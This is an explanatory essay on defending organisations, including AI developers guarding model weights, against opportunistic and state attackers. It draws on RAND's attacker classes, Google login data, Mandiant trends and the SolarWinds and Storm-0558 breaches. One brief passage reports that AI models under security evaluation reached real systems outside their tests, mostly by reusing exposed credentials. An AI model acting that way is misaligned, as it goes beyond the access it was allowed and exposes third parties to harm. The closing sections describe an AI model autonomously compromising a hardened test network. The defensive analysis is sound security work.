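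Far fewer people could use the biology dataset. The most likely thieves are a rival laboratory, a drug company or an employee about to join one of them. If several laboratories have run the same experiments, a thief can choose the one with the weakest defences, but if only the company has, the thief has to steal from it. The company can't make a rival forget stolen results, but the harm doesn't last forever. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "shelf life" for how long AI research know-how stays valuable before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it. If the company plans to publish in eight months, it needs to withstand industrial spies and its own insiders, both in OC3, until then. It would need stronger defences if a state wanted the data for a weapons programme.

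An AI model's weights would attract states, rival companies and criminals who want a model without safeguards. According to RAND (2024), a rival would need the training data, the algorithms and a great deal of computing power to reproduce the weights. The computing power alone reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

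Thieves who would settle for a slightly older model have little reason to steal one, since they can download one free. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project on the risks of releasing models openly, cites an estimate that downloadable models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Zhang adds that in some areas they already seem to be as good or better. Anyone who still steals a closed model's weights probably wants the lead itself, which only a few companies have. A state could start with whichever of them had the weakest defences, but it has enough people to attack them all.

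A theft of weights is also permanent, because the thief can copy, modify and share the file, and the developer can't recall it. By RAND's count in 2024, at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had already leaked. The company therefore needs absolute security for its weights against OC4 attackers, and against OC5 attackers if a leading state is likely to make stealing the model a top priority.

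A single goal for all three assets would either leave the weights exposed or impose very burdensome rules on people who never touch the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the measures needed against OC4 and OC5 to change how an organisation works, for example by restricting researchers' travel and communication. They suggest a company that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights than its research know-how might reasonably protect the weights against OC4 and the know-how only against OC2. Separate goals make sense only if the systems are separate, because if an intruder can get from the billing system to the weights, the billing system needs to be as secure as the weights.

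### Planning for spies and neglecting the basics

Some organisations prepare for the most frightening attacker but leave easier entry routes open. SecurityWeek's *Security, Know Thine Enemy*, an undated column, describes a consultant's visit to a company 18 months after a breach. The company had two guards, a wall of monitors and turnstiles that opened with a badge. When an employee called out that she had forgotten her badge, the guards let her through.

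The columnist, who had often discussed APTs with organisations, thought about three quarters of those who raised the subject were asking the wrong questions. A company that spends $750,000 of a $1 million budget on tools for catching APTs may not have enough money or staff left to deal with ordinary malware. In theory those tools should also catch simpler attacks, but the columnist found that people tend to leave these to somebody else.

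This advice is based on one person's impression, but RAND's ratings support it. Exploiting flaws that already have patches is among the methods most likely to work for OC4 and OC5, so an unpatched server helps spies as well as petty criminals. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A company is probably making this mistake if it buys intelligence reports on foreign hacking groups but can't say which of its own servers face the internet, or whether former employees' accounts still work.

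RAND generally recommends getting the measures for one level working properly before paying for the next. It makes an exception for organisations that need to move up several levels within a few years, because they may have to start early on measures that take a long time to build.

### Assuming that a small firm is no target

A small firm that supplies or hosts a larger one can attract targeted attackers even if its own data contains nothing a spy would want. Home Depot's attackers got in with a supplier's password. At the top of NIST's targeting scale, the attacker pursues an organisation's suppliers and partners as well as the organisation itself. Bodeau and Graubart warn that an organisation holding information about high-value targets is itself a likely target for APTs, and they list using one victim to reach another among attackers' typical goals.

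When a firm lists what an attacker might want, the usual mistake is to include its files but leave out its access to customers' systems. A company that maintains factory machines may hold no secrets, but it may have a permanent connection to the network of every factory it serves. The list should include passwords, keys and remote connections, and for each of them the firm should ask who would want to attack the customer whose systems it opens.

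An attacker who wants one particular customer can't substitute another, but may be able to choose among that customer's suppliers. If 50 suppliers have access to the customer's network, one of them can make itself a less likely target by being harder to breach than the other 49. The customer gains very little from this, because the attacker needs to breach only one supplier.

A firm that gives itself the lowest score for targeting in NIST's guide should not conclude that nobody will attack it, because the guide's scale allows for opportunistic attackers. However, the guide also says that adversaries who are not actively targeting specific organisations "are not expected to initiate threat events", which could encourage complacency. Taken literally, this is wrong about opportunists such as the FortiGate attacker, who had not picked out any of the victims.

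### How far to trust the classes

RAND's budgets and ratings are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people, and most of those who commented on the ratings covered fewer than half of the methods. They agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, where the stakes are highest. RAND thought its assessments might well be too low, because most of the best-resourced state attacks never become public. It also described the classes as thresholds on a continuum, so a gang whose budget passes $1 million does not thereby gain a state's abilities.

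RAND defines attackers more exactly than it defines security levels. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, RAND describes an OC2 attacker in dollars and weeks, but says only that an SL2 system can "likely thwart" most such attempts, without giving a probability.

AI creates a bigger problem for RAND's scale, which assumes that each class of attacker can do everything the classes below it can, and that skill, staff and money increase together. That was a reasonable simplification in 2024, but AI now gives small groups some abilities that only states used to have. RAND marked the methods it thought could change very rapidly, including deceiving staff and cracking passwords, but not the discovery of zero-days, which AI has since sped up.

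Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang designed the scheme for judging who might misuse an AI model, but it also suits theft. Suppose three people have $50,000 and AI agents that can find many zero-days. Their staff and budget put them between OC2 and OC3, while their supply of zero-days would have put them in OC4 in 2024. But they can't tap a telephone network, and they would struggle to get a spy hired.

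Writing down what this group can do is more useful than assigning it a single OC level. It can find new flaws in the company's software, but it can't enter the company's buildings or intercept its calls. A defender who records the group as OC2 will underestimate its exploits, while recording it as OC4 will mean paying for protection against wiretaps that the group can't carry out.

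## Clearing the opportunist's bar

A few ordinary controls stop most opportunistic attackers. An organisation that expects to be targeted by spies needs these controls too, because spies also use stolen passwords and unpatched servers.

According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), exploits accounted for 32% of intrusions in 2025, phishing by telephone for 11%, an earlier compromise by another intruder for 10%, stolen credentials for 9%, and phishing by email for 6%. But in cloud services, telephone phishing led with 23% and exploits accounted for only 6%, Kovacs (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026: Initial Access Handoff Shrinks From Hours to 22 Seconds*, a SecurityWeek article on Mandiant's findings.

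These figures are shares of successful intrusions, so the figure for email is low partly because filters work, and it is not a reason to switch them off. Mandiant also describes its cases as targeted attack activity, and its clients have usually had a serious breach, so the figures include both espionage and theft and probably leave out many minor break-ins.

A defender should start by securing sign-in, because a stolen password can give an attacker access to a fully patched server. The next step is to remove unneeded services, which reduces the number that need patching.

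### Phishing-resistant sign-in

Attackers get passwords by phishing, by guessing and from old breaches of other websites. A second proof of identity stops most of these attackers, but some kinds work much better than others. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence, drawn from real attempts to hijack Google accounts.

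When a sign-in looks suspicious, Google asks for extra proof, called a challenge. The researchers matched three collections of known attacks with Google's sign-in records from February to May 2018. They found 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers who had stolen passwords in bulk, and 453 to attackers who had targeted 214 particular accounts. The table gives the percentage of challenges that the attacker did not pass. Brackets show margins of error of five points or more, and a dash means there were fewer than ten cases.

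| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100 (±25) | 100 (±28) | – |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100 | 99 | 90 (±9) |
| Code by text message | 100 | 96 | 76 (±6) |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100 | 94 (±7) | – |
| Code from the phone's settings | 100 (±7) | 100 (±5) | – |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100 | 92 | – |
| Answer to a security question | – | 93 | – |
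| Date the account was created | – | 91 (±5) | 100 (±22) |
| Naming the backup email address | 73 | 68 | 79 (±26) |
| Code sent to any email address | – | 61 (±5) | – |
| Code sent to any phone | 100 | 45 | – |
| Naming the registered phone number | 100 (±16) | 26 | 50 (±20) |
| Naming the last sign-in location | 100 (±28) | 10 | – |

Almost any extra login check stops a bot. Text-message codes also stop nearly all bulk phishing, but 24% of targeted attacks got past them, compared with 4% of bulk phishing attacks. For phone prompts, the figures were 10% and 1%.

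The targeted attackers also kept trying. Some got in only at the ninth challenge, and others gave up only after the twelfth. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of beating a text-message code, an attacker with five attempts would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.76⁵). Real attempts on one person are not independent, but a defence that stops three attempts in four is much weaker against someone who keeps trying.

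*New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's own account of the study, describes criminals who charged about $750 to break into one chosen account. If the first email failed, they kept trying for a month or more. Google estimated that only one user in a million faced this level of risk. We would expect the number to be low because the attack takes work on each victim.

A phisher can beat a one-time code by relaying it. The victim types a password into a fake page, the attacker enters it on the real site, and the real site sends the victim a code. The victim then types the code into the fake page too. A phone prompt does somewhat better because it shows where the sign-in is coming from, so the victim may notice the wrong country.

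A security key is a small device that works only with the web address where its owner registered it. A fake page has a different address, so it gets nothing an attacker can use, even if the victim is fooled. Passkeys, which do the same job from a phone or laptop, also check the address. Security keys' 100% scores in the study are weak statistical evidence because very few attackers encountered one. The sample included just two targeted attacks on accounts with keys, and both failed. The stronger reason to trust keys is the address check, which doesn't depend on the user spotting the fake.

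The other percentages also need caution. Google gave each account the strongest challenge available rather than a random one, so the results may partly reflect that people who had registered a phone were more careful in other ways. The study also counted as blocked some bots that may only have been checking whether passwords worked. When attacks are counted per account rather than per challenge, Google's system stopped 92% of those that began with phishing. This is lower than the rate for the best challenges because many accounts had only weak ones.

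Security keys fail when an organisation keeps an easier sign-in method as a fallback, because the attacker will choose that one. They also don't stop an attacker who steals a session cookie, the file that keeps a browser signed in, because whoever holds it doesn't have to sign in. People lose keys too. Google users who had enrolled in two-factor authentication passed only 67% of security-key challenges, so an organisation should issue everyone a spare and expect calls to the help desk.

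### Needless internet-facing services

Anyone can attack a service that accepts connections from the internet. The defender scans its own addresses from outside, lists the services that respond, and switches off those it doesn't need. If only staff use a service, the defender can put it behind a gateway that makes them sign in first.

In a 2026 campaign, an attacker used AI agents to break into at least 440 servers running PaperCut, software that manages office printers. According to the security company GreyNoise, the servers belonged to at least 395 organisations in 48 countries, and the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in just under four hours. Few organisations need their print server to be reachable from the internet, and blocking that access would have prevented this initial break-in. SC Media reports that the attacker gained full administrative control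 at only 12 of the victims, but at one, an American high school, this took seven minutes.

This control usually fails because of forgotten equipment. Mandiant warns that companies often install network devices and then forget them, and a company can't switch off a device it hasn't listed. Attackers can also get in through the gateway itself. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes one group that exploited two zero-days in the same remote-access product within three months.

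### Patching, and a time to exploit of minus seven days

Patching stops attackers from using a known flaw, but most organisations are slow at it. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Verizon's median was much shorter, at 43 days, but either figure leaves an opportunist plenty of time. Faster patching is possible. In Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), a British public body with over 1,000 staff, most of them working remotely, said it now applied patches within 14 days.

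A defender who can't patch everything at once should start with internet-facing flaws that are easy to exploit. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, an article on Mandiant's study of flaws disclosed in 2023, compares two of them. Opportunists quickly automated attacks on a simple flaw in a payment plugin for WordPress websites. A flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software got immediate public attention, but exploiting it required defeating several protections and took attackers much longer. News coverage was a poor guide to which flaws attackers would exploit, since 58% of the flaws that made the news were not known to have been exploited.

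Even perfect patching would not be enough. Mandiant's "time to exploit" is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack using the flaw, and it is negative if the attack came first. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to 32 in 2021 and 2022, 5 in 2023, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. The 2025 estimate means that attackers began using a flaw, on average, a week before its patch existed, so a company that installed every patch within minutes would still have been exposed for that week.

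The mean can be negative even when attackers exploit some flaws only after a patch is out. Suppose they exploit one flaw 40 days before its patch, another 20 days before, and a third 39 days after. The mean is −7 days, yet a company that patches within a month is protected before attackers exploit the third. A few zero-days that attackers used secretly for a long time can lower the mean a lot, which helps explain why Garrity, using a broader list of flaws, found a median of 80 days from publication to known exploitation.

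The measure also records only the first attacker, and others follow. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the patches of July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. Prompt patching would have stopped those three, but it would not have removed the first two from a server they had already entered. After patching a flaw that attackers were already using, the defender therefore has to look for signs of a break-in.

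The time after a patch is released is also getting more dangerous. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework built to study patches and write exploits from them. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) cites Symantec's Dick O'Brien, who says organisations should adopt an "assume exploit" mindset. That means running fewer exposed services and limiting what an intruder can reach from a compromised server. Mandiant's 2025 cases support his view, since the three flaws that attackers exploited most often were all zero-days in internet-facing business software.

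### Passwords and keys left in code

Developers sometimes write the credentials a program needs for databases and other services straight into its code. Anyone who obtains the code can use those credentials, as the thieves who scanned 1.8 million Android apps did. The credentials usually work without a second proof of identity, so strong sign-in protections for staff don't prevent their misuse.

The remedy is to keep credentials in a separate, guarded store and have the program fetch them when it runs. A scanner can check each change to the code and reject any that contains a key. Mandiant also recommends replacing keys automatically and often, so that a stolen key soon expires, and limiting each key to what its program needs, so that a stolen key gives little access.

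The most common mistake is to delete an exposed key from the code but leave it active. Old versions of the code still contain the key, and someone may already have copied it, so the owner has to revoke it. Keys also turn up outside code. Mandiant investigated malware that looked for AI command-line tools on the infected machine and prompted them to find configuration files and developers' tokens. A supplier may also hold a company's keys, in which case a breach at the supplier exposes them.

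### Identity checks at the help desk

An attacker who can't get past a security key can call the help desk, claim to be an employee who has lost one, and ask for a reset. Attackers also call employees directly. In the first half of 2025, one group talked staff into approving fake copies of business applications, which gave the group access to company data. The victims later received extortion demands.

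Many help desks check callers by asking for facts such as a staff number or a date of birth. Google's results suggest that such checks are weak: asking for a phone number stopped only 26% of bulk phishers, and asking for the last sign-in location stopped 10%. Recognizing the caller's voice is no longer good evidence either, since software can imitate it. A better procedure is to hang up and call the number on file, or to have the employee's manager confirm the request. For administrators, who have the most access, the company can require a meeting in person.

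These checks fail when staff make exceptions, and staff are under constant pressure to make them because most callers really are locked out. Clear wording can help. Doerfler and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers persuaded 50% of participants to hand over a text-message code, but only 8% when the message carried a better warning. This suggests that people resist a request more easily when they have been told exactly what to refuse, although the experiment was not about help desks.

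### Backups an intruder cannot delete

Backups let a ransomware victim restore its files without paying, so criminals now destroy the backups first. In one case Mandiant investigated, the intruders took over the servers that managed the backups, found passwords stored there, and wiped millions of backup files from cloud storage along with dozens of local copies.

To survive this, the company needs at least one copy in storage that blocks all changes and deletions for a fixed period, no matter who requests them. Mandiant also advises running backups on accounts separate from the company's main login system, so that an intruder who becomes an administrator of the office network does not automatically control the backups as well. The company also has to practise restoring from the backups. Otherwise it may discover during an attack that the copies are incomplete, or that the restore tools were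 on the machines it has lost.

Backups don't protect against data theft. A gang that has copied customer records can threaten to publish them even if the victim recovers quickly, and 40% of the incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025 involved stolen data. A backup is also another copy of the data, so it needs the same protection against unauthorized reading as the original.

### The 22-second hand-off

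The median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and its partner gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to sell its access on criminal forums, but now often installs the partner's malware during the original infection, so the hand-off needs no human action.

The figure comes from the 9% of Mandiant's investigations in which one group passed access to another, a share that was 4% in 2022. It does not mean that files are encrypted within half a minute. In one case, about 70 minutes passed between a fake browser update infecting a machine and the second group starting to work on the network by hand. That group then destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware.

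A laptop that triggers an alert about a fake browser update may already contain a ransomware gang's tools. A security team might once have left such a seemingly trivial alert until the next morning, but it should now disconnect the laptop from the network immediately, at any hour, and look for anything else the fake update installed before returning the laptop to its owner. Software can disconnect the laptop automatically. It will sometimes cut off an employee over a false alarm, but losing a laptop for an hour is far less disruptive than rebuilding a network.

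### Insurance claims among certified firms

The best-known evidence that basic controls reduce losses comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government certification scheme that covers five controls: firewalls, secure settings, security updates, control of user accounts, and protection against malware. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recalls that government investigators had studied attacks on several large organisations. They judged every attacker capable, but one or more of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing.

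Anne W also reports that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, according to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. In an earlier comparison, based on 2022 claims, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy.

Selection bias probably makes both figures look too favourable, since firms that volunteer for a security check are likely to be unusually careful already. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. In Pye Tait's surveys, certified firms rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for firms that had never held a certificate, and most thought they would have adopted the controls anyway. The free insurance is also limited to organisations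 with a turnover below £20 million, so we can learn little about large companies from the comparison.

Even a large selection effect would not explain the whole difference in claims. Suppose careful firms would have made 60% fewer claims than other firms without the scheme. That would be 40 claims for every 100 made by other firms, and certification would have cut those 40 to 8, a fall of 80%. The 60% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the selection effect.

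Compulsory certification reduces the problem, because careless firms have to take part too. The wealth manager St. James's Place required its partner firms to obtain the version of the certificate that includes independent testing, and the NCSC reports around 80% fewer security incidents. However, this is a single before-and-after comparison published by the scheme's own sponsor. Of 315 current and former certificate holders in Pye Tait's survey, only 8% had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage their suppliers, while 35% had not and 57% found it too difficult to say.

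The controls probably prevent many ordinary losses, though fewer than 92% of them. Insurance data can't show how well the controls work against spies, because companies don't file claims for thefts they never notice.

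## Why a determined attacker usually gets in

Ordinary controls make any one break-in attempt less likely to work. But a targeted attacker can make many attempts, wherever the defenses look weakest, and needs only one to succeed. A company with a few thousand employees has thousands of passwords, laptops and phones, as well as servers, buildings and suppliers with their own connections to its systems. As Herley argued, ordinary internet users don't face an attacker who tries everything, but a company targeted by a state comes close to facing one.

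### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, that comes to 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. An attacker who tries once a week would reach 90% in under eleven months.

Better defences delay a break-in. Halving each attempt's chance of success from 5% to 2.5% raises the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of a break-in from 45 to 91. Cutting it to 1% raises the number to 230, or more than four years of weekly attempts. That delay can be long enough to protect data that will soon lose its value, but it only postpones the break-in if the data will stay valuable for decades. For example, a company that plans to publish a dataset in eight months faces about 35 weekly attempts before then. The chance of a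 break-in before publication is 83% if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and 30% if each has a 1% chance.

The formula applies to the number of ways in as well as the number of attempts. If an attacker can reach 200 of a company's machines, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing an exploitable mistake, there is an 87% chance that at least one does.

### When one attempt changes the next

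Real attempts are not independent. The table starts from the same 5% chance on the first attempt and shows how much the total chance of success depends on what happens after a failure. The inputs are invented because nobody can observe p for a real company.

| After a failed attempt | Chance of entry within 14 attempts | Within 45 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 51% | 90% |
| The attacker learns, and the next attempt's chance rises by one percentage point | 82% | Over 99% |
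| The attacker repeats a method that can work on only one company in ten | 10% | 10% |
| The defender makes a repair that cuts the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 32% | 39% |
| The attacker has a 20% chance of being noticed, and gives up if so | 20% | 21% |

Repeating a method that has failed is mostly a waste of time. In the third row, one company in ten has a weakness that the method exploits half the time. After a few failures, the attacker is almost certainly facing a company without that weakness. So a capable attacker changes methods, and counting attempts exaggerates the danger from someone who knows only one method.

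Repairing weaknesses between attempts has a large effect. If the first attempt has a 5% chance of working and each failure makes the next a tenth less likely to work, the chances run 5%, 4.5%, 4.05% and so on. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds then stays below 40%, however many the attacker makes. A real company would struggle to keep this up, because hiring people and installing software create new weaknesses. To hold the attacker's chances down, it has to fix weaknesses faster than it adds them.

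Noticing the attacker helps much less if the defences aren't then improved. In the last row, an attacker gives up once noticed, but an APT comes back. If the defences are no better when it returns, it still needs 45 attempts for a 90% chance of getting in, spread over about ten campaigns instead of one. If each campaign takes three months to prepare, the defender gains time, but the attacker still gets in eventually.

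### What hindered the NSA's own hackers

Rob Joyce ran Tailored Access Operations, the unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that broke into foreign networks. In January 2016 he gave a conference talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), on how to make such break-ins harder. His staff succeeded largely through patience. "We'll poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in," he said, according to The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016).

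Joyce warned companies not to dismiss small failures. If a test of a network finds 97 things in order and three obscure ones wrong, a state will look for those three. If a supplier asks a company to open its network over a weekend so that an engineer can repair something remotely, an attacker who has been watching may use that opening too. Other openings Joyce mentioned were heating controls and laptops on which employees had let their children install games. His teams sometimes tested a network, reported its weaknesses, and found the same ones two years later.

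According to Joyce, attackers like the NSA did not rely much on zero-days, because on any large network there were routes that were "easier, less risky and quite often more productive". Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System* lists what he said would make his work harder:

- giving access to important systems only to people who need it
- dividing the network into separate parts
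- installing patches, and allowing only approved programs to run
- removing passwords from code, along with old systems that send passwords unencrypted

Joyce described a separate device that records all the traffic on a network as one of his "worst nightmares", a remark quoted by Endace (2017), which sells such equipment. He added that someone has to be paying attention to what the device records.

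Joyce had reasons to play down zero-days, since he was a serving official and many people in his audience suspected the NSA of hoarding them. Most of his advice was also standard. But RAND's experts, who had no such motive, gave known flaws and deception a high chance of success for leading states. More recent evidence supports this. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, AI models from four companies reached real systems outside the tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

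### Routes that stay open

A company that followed all of Joyce's advice would still have weaknesses it could not fully remove. It can't patch a flaw that its software's maker has not discovered, and there are evidently many of these. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He added that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). An attacker who found any of those flaws first could have used it. Faster fixes should eventually leave attackers with fewer flaws, but in the meantime AI can find them for attackers too.

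Joyce's view that zero-days are overrated may be out of date. States preferred other routes partly because zero-days were scarce and expensive. OpenAI now rates the cyber abilities of its GPT-6.2 models as "Critical". That rating is for models that can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal.

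Insiders do not need to break in, because they already have access. Joyce took over his unit in April 2013, weeks before newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor with legitimate access, had copied from the NSA. The agency's skill at breaking into other networks had not prevented this. A company can check people before hiring them and limit what each of them can read, but some people will still need access to administer the systems and work with the data.

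Physical access gets around many network defences. Joyce said his teams sometimes scouted a target in person as well as electronically, and that removable media such as USB sticks were particularly useful for reaching air-gapped systems. An air gap cuts a system off from the internet, but people still have to carry updates and results in and out.

Attacks through suppliers and stolen logins are also hard to prevent, partly because the weakness may be on somebody else's network. In two of the best-documented state intrusions, the victims' own perimeter defenses hardly mattered.

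### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds made Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders broke into SolarWinds and hid a backdoor in Orion's updates, which the company then signed and distributed as genuine. About 18,000 customers received the altered software from March 2020 onwards. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

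The first stage looked like a scalable attack, because one altered update reached all 18,000 victims, but the intruders then chose which of them to spy on. In February 2021 the White House said that they had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Most of the 18,000 were probably protected more by being of little interest to the intruders than by any security they had installed.

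Customers who followed good practice and installed the updates promptly also installed the backdoor. It stayed hidden until December 2020, when the security company FireEye investigated the theft of its own red-team tools and traced the break-in to Orion.

But the backdoor was useless unless it could contact the intruders' server. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told a senator in 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised it. The agency had seen this work on some networks, but said some organisations could not operate under such a restriction. This is an exception to Bellovin's verdict that a firewall gives no help against an APT, even though the firewall could not have kept the altered update out.

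### The theft of Microsoft email, 2023

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully. It found that the group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. Microsoft uses these keys to issue tokens, the digital passes that prove who a user is once they have signed in. With the stolen key the group could issue its own tokens, so it didn't need the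 victims' passwords or second factors. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the group use it to open organisations' mailboxes too.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic warning for keys that were too old. Other large cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

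The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft on 15 June, through unusual activity in the department's mail systems. The next day, an alert that its staff had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. Similar alerts had been false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway.

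Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key, including that an insider took it when it was created, but still did not know by the end of the review. It suspects a link with an earlier break-in by the same group. Microsoft had bought a smaller company in 2020 and given one of that company's engineers access to the corporate network, without discovering that the engineer's laptop was already compromised. In 2021 the group captured a token from that access and used it to pose as the engineer, a clear example of a stolen session. Microsoft has no specific evidence that this break-in led to the theft of the key.

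The board's finding is convincing even though nobody knows how the key was stolen or what would have prevented the theft. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, it would have been useless by 2023.

It is less clear whether Microsoft could have kept Storm-0558 out for good. As soon as the company cancelled the key, the group started phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Google has linked the group to the 2009 break-ins at Google and dozens of other companies, where the intruders were already looking for sign-in systems and the engineers who built them. Joyce sat on the board, as he mentions in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). The finding he signed is consistent with what he said in a talk eight years earlier, that patient attackers get into large networks, often through mistakes the owner could have corrected.

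### A hardened network at $168 a run

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published evidence of how cheap a skilled attempt has become. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the simulated network of a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and security experts reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not deliberately leave a way in.

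In AISI's test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

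The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public versions. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but in effect they started from a foothold inside the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer mistakes to find.

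Because of the setup error, the test is weaker evidence about whether a model can break into a network than about what it can do once inside. It suggests that a model like this could take over a small, well-designed network from a single compromised laptop if nobody is watching. The test didn't measure how often the model would compromise that first laptop, or how far it would get before a security team cut it off.

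The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is enough to show that it was not just lucky, but every run was against the same network. A single weakness that the model could reliably find would produce the same score, so we can't infer that it would have compromised 12 different hardened networks. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than this test measured.

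At $168 each, 45 attempts cost $7,560, which is within the budget of a single professional attacker (RAND's OC2 class). Most criminals can't buy GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, since OpenAI reserves the less restricted version for approved users. But the NCSC says that attackers already combine automated hacking tools with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that this has made attackers faster and more persistent and lowered their costs, although the weaknesses they exploit are not new. Persisting for months used to require a salaried team, but small groups are becoming able to afford it.

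### Does the expert always get in?

Schneier based his claim that "the expert always gets in" on the experience of professional testers. In a talk the following year, he said more bluntly that "our defences don't work, period" against an adversary with enough skill and money, according to *Against an Adequately Skilled, Adequately Funded Adversary, Our Defenses Don't Work*.

The claim that a determined attacker with adequate skill and funding usually gets in is close to being true by definition, because if an attacker fails, we can always say that their skill or funding was inadequate. It is more useful to ask how many attackers could breach a particular network and how long they would need. Penetration testers' record doesn't settle this. Testers have the client's permission, so they lose little if somebody notices them, whereas a spy may lose tools, servers and months of work. But a test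 usually lasts weeks, and a state can wait for years.

Critics of the claim can reply that attackers also have budgets, superiors and a fear of exposure. Joyce preferred "less risky" routes, which shows that even the NSA took risk into account. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of Storm-0558's servers forced the group to use less sophisticated ones in 2023, which were easier to identify once the investigation began. RAND estimates that the leading states can run only a handful of OC5 operations a year, so most organisations will never face one.

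Herley's condition for a profitable attack can also include the cost of exposure. Suppose a state values some data at $10 million and has a 5% chance of getting it with each attempt, so an attempt is worth $500,000 on average. Each attempt costs $50,000, and if the defender exposes it, the state also loses $3 million worth of exploits and infrastructure. With a 20% chance of exposure, the average total cost is $650,000 and the attempt isn't worth making, but with a 10% chance the cost falls to $350,000 and the attempt is worthwhile. In this example, the defender deters a targeted attacker by being good at detection and doesn't have to be a less attractive target than others.

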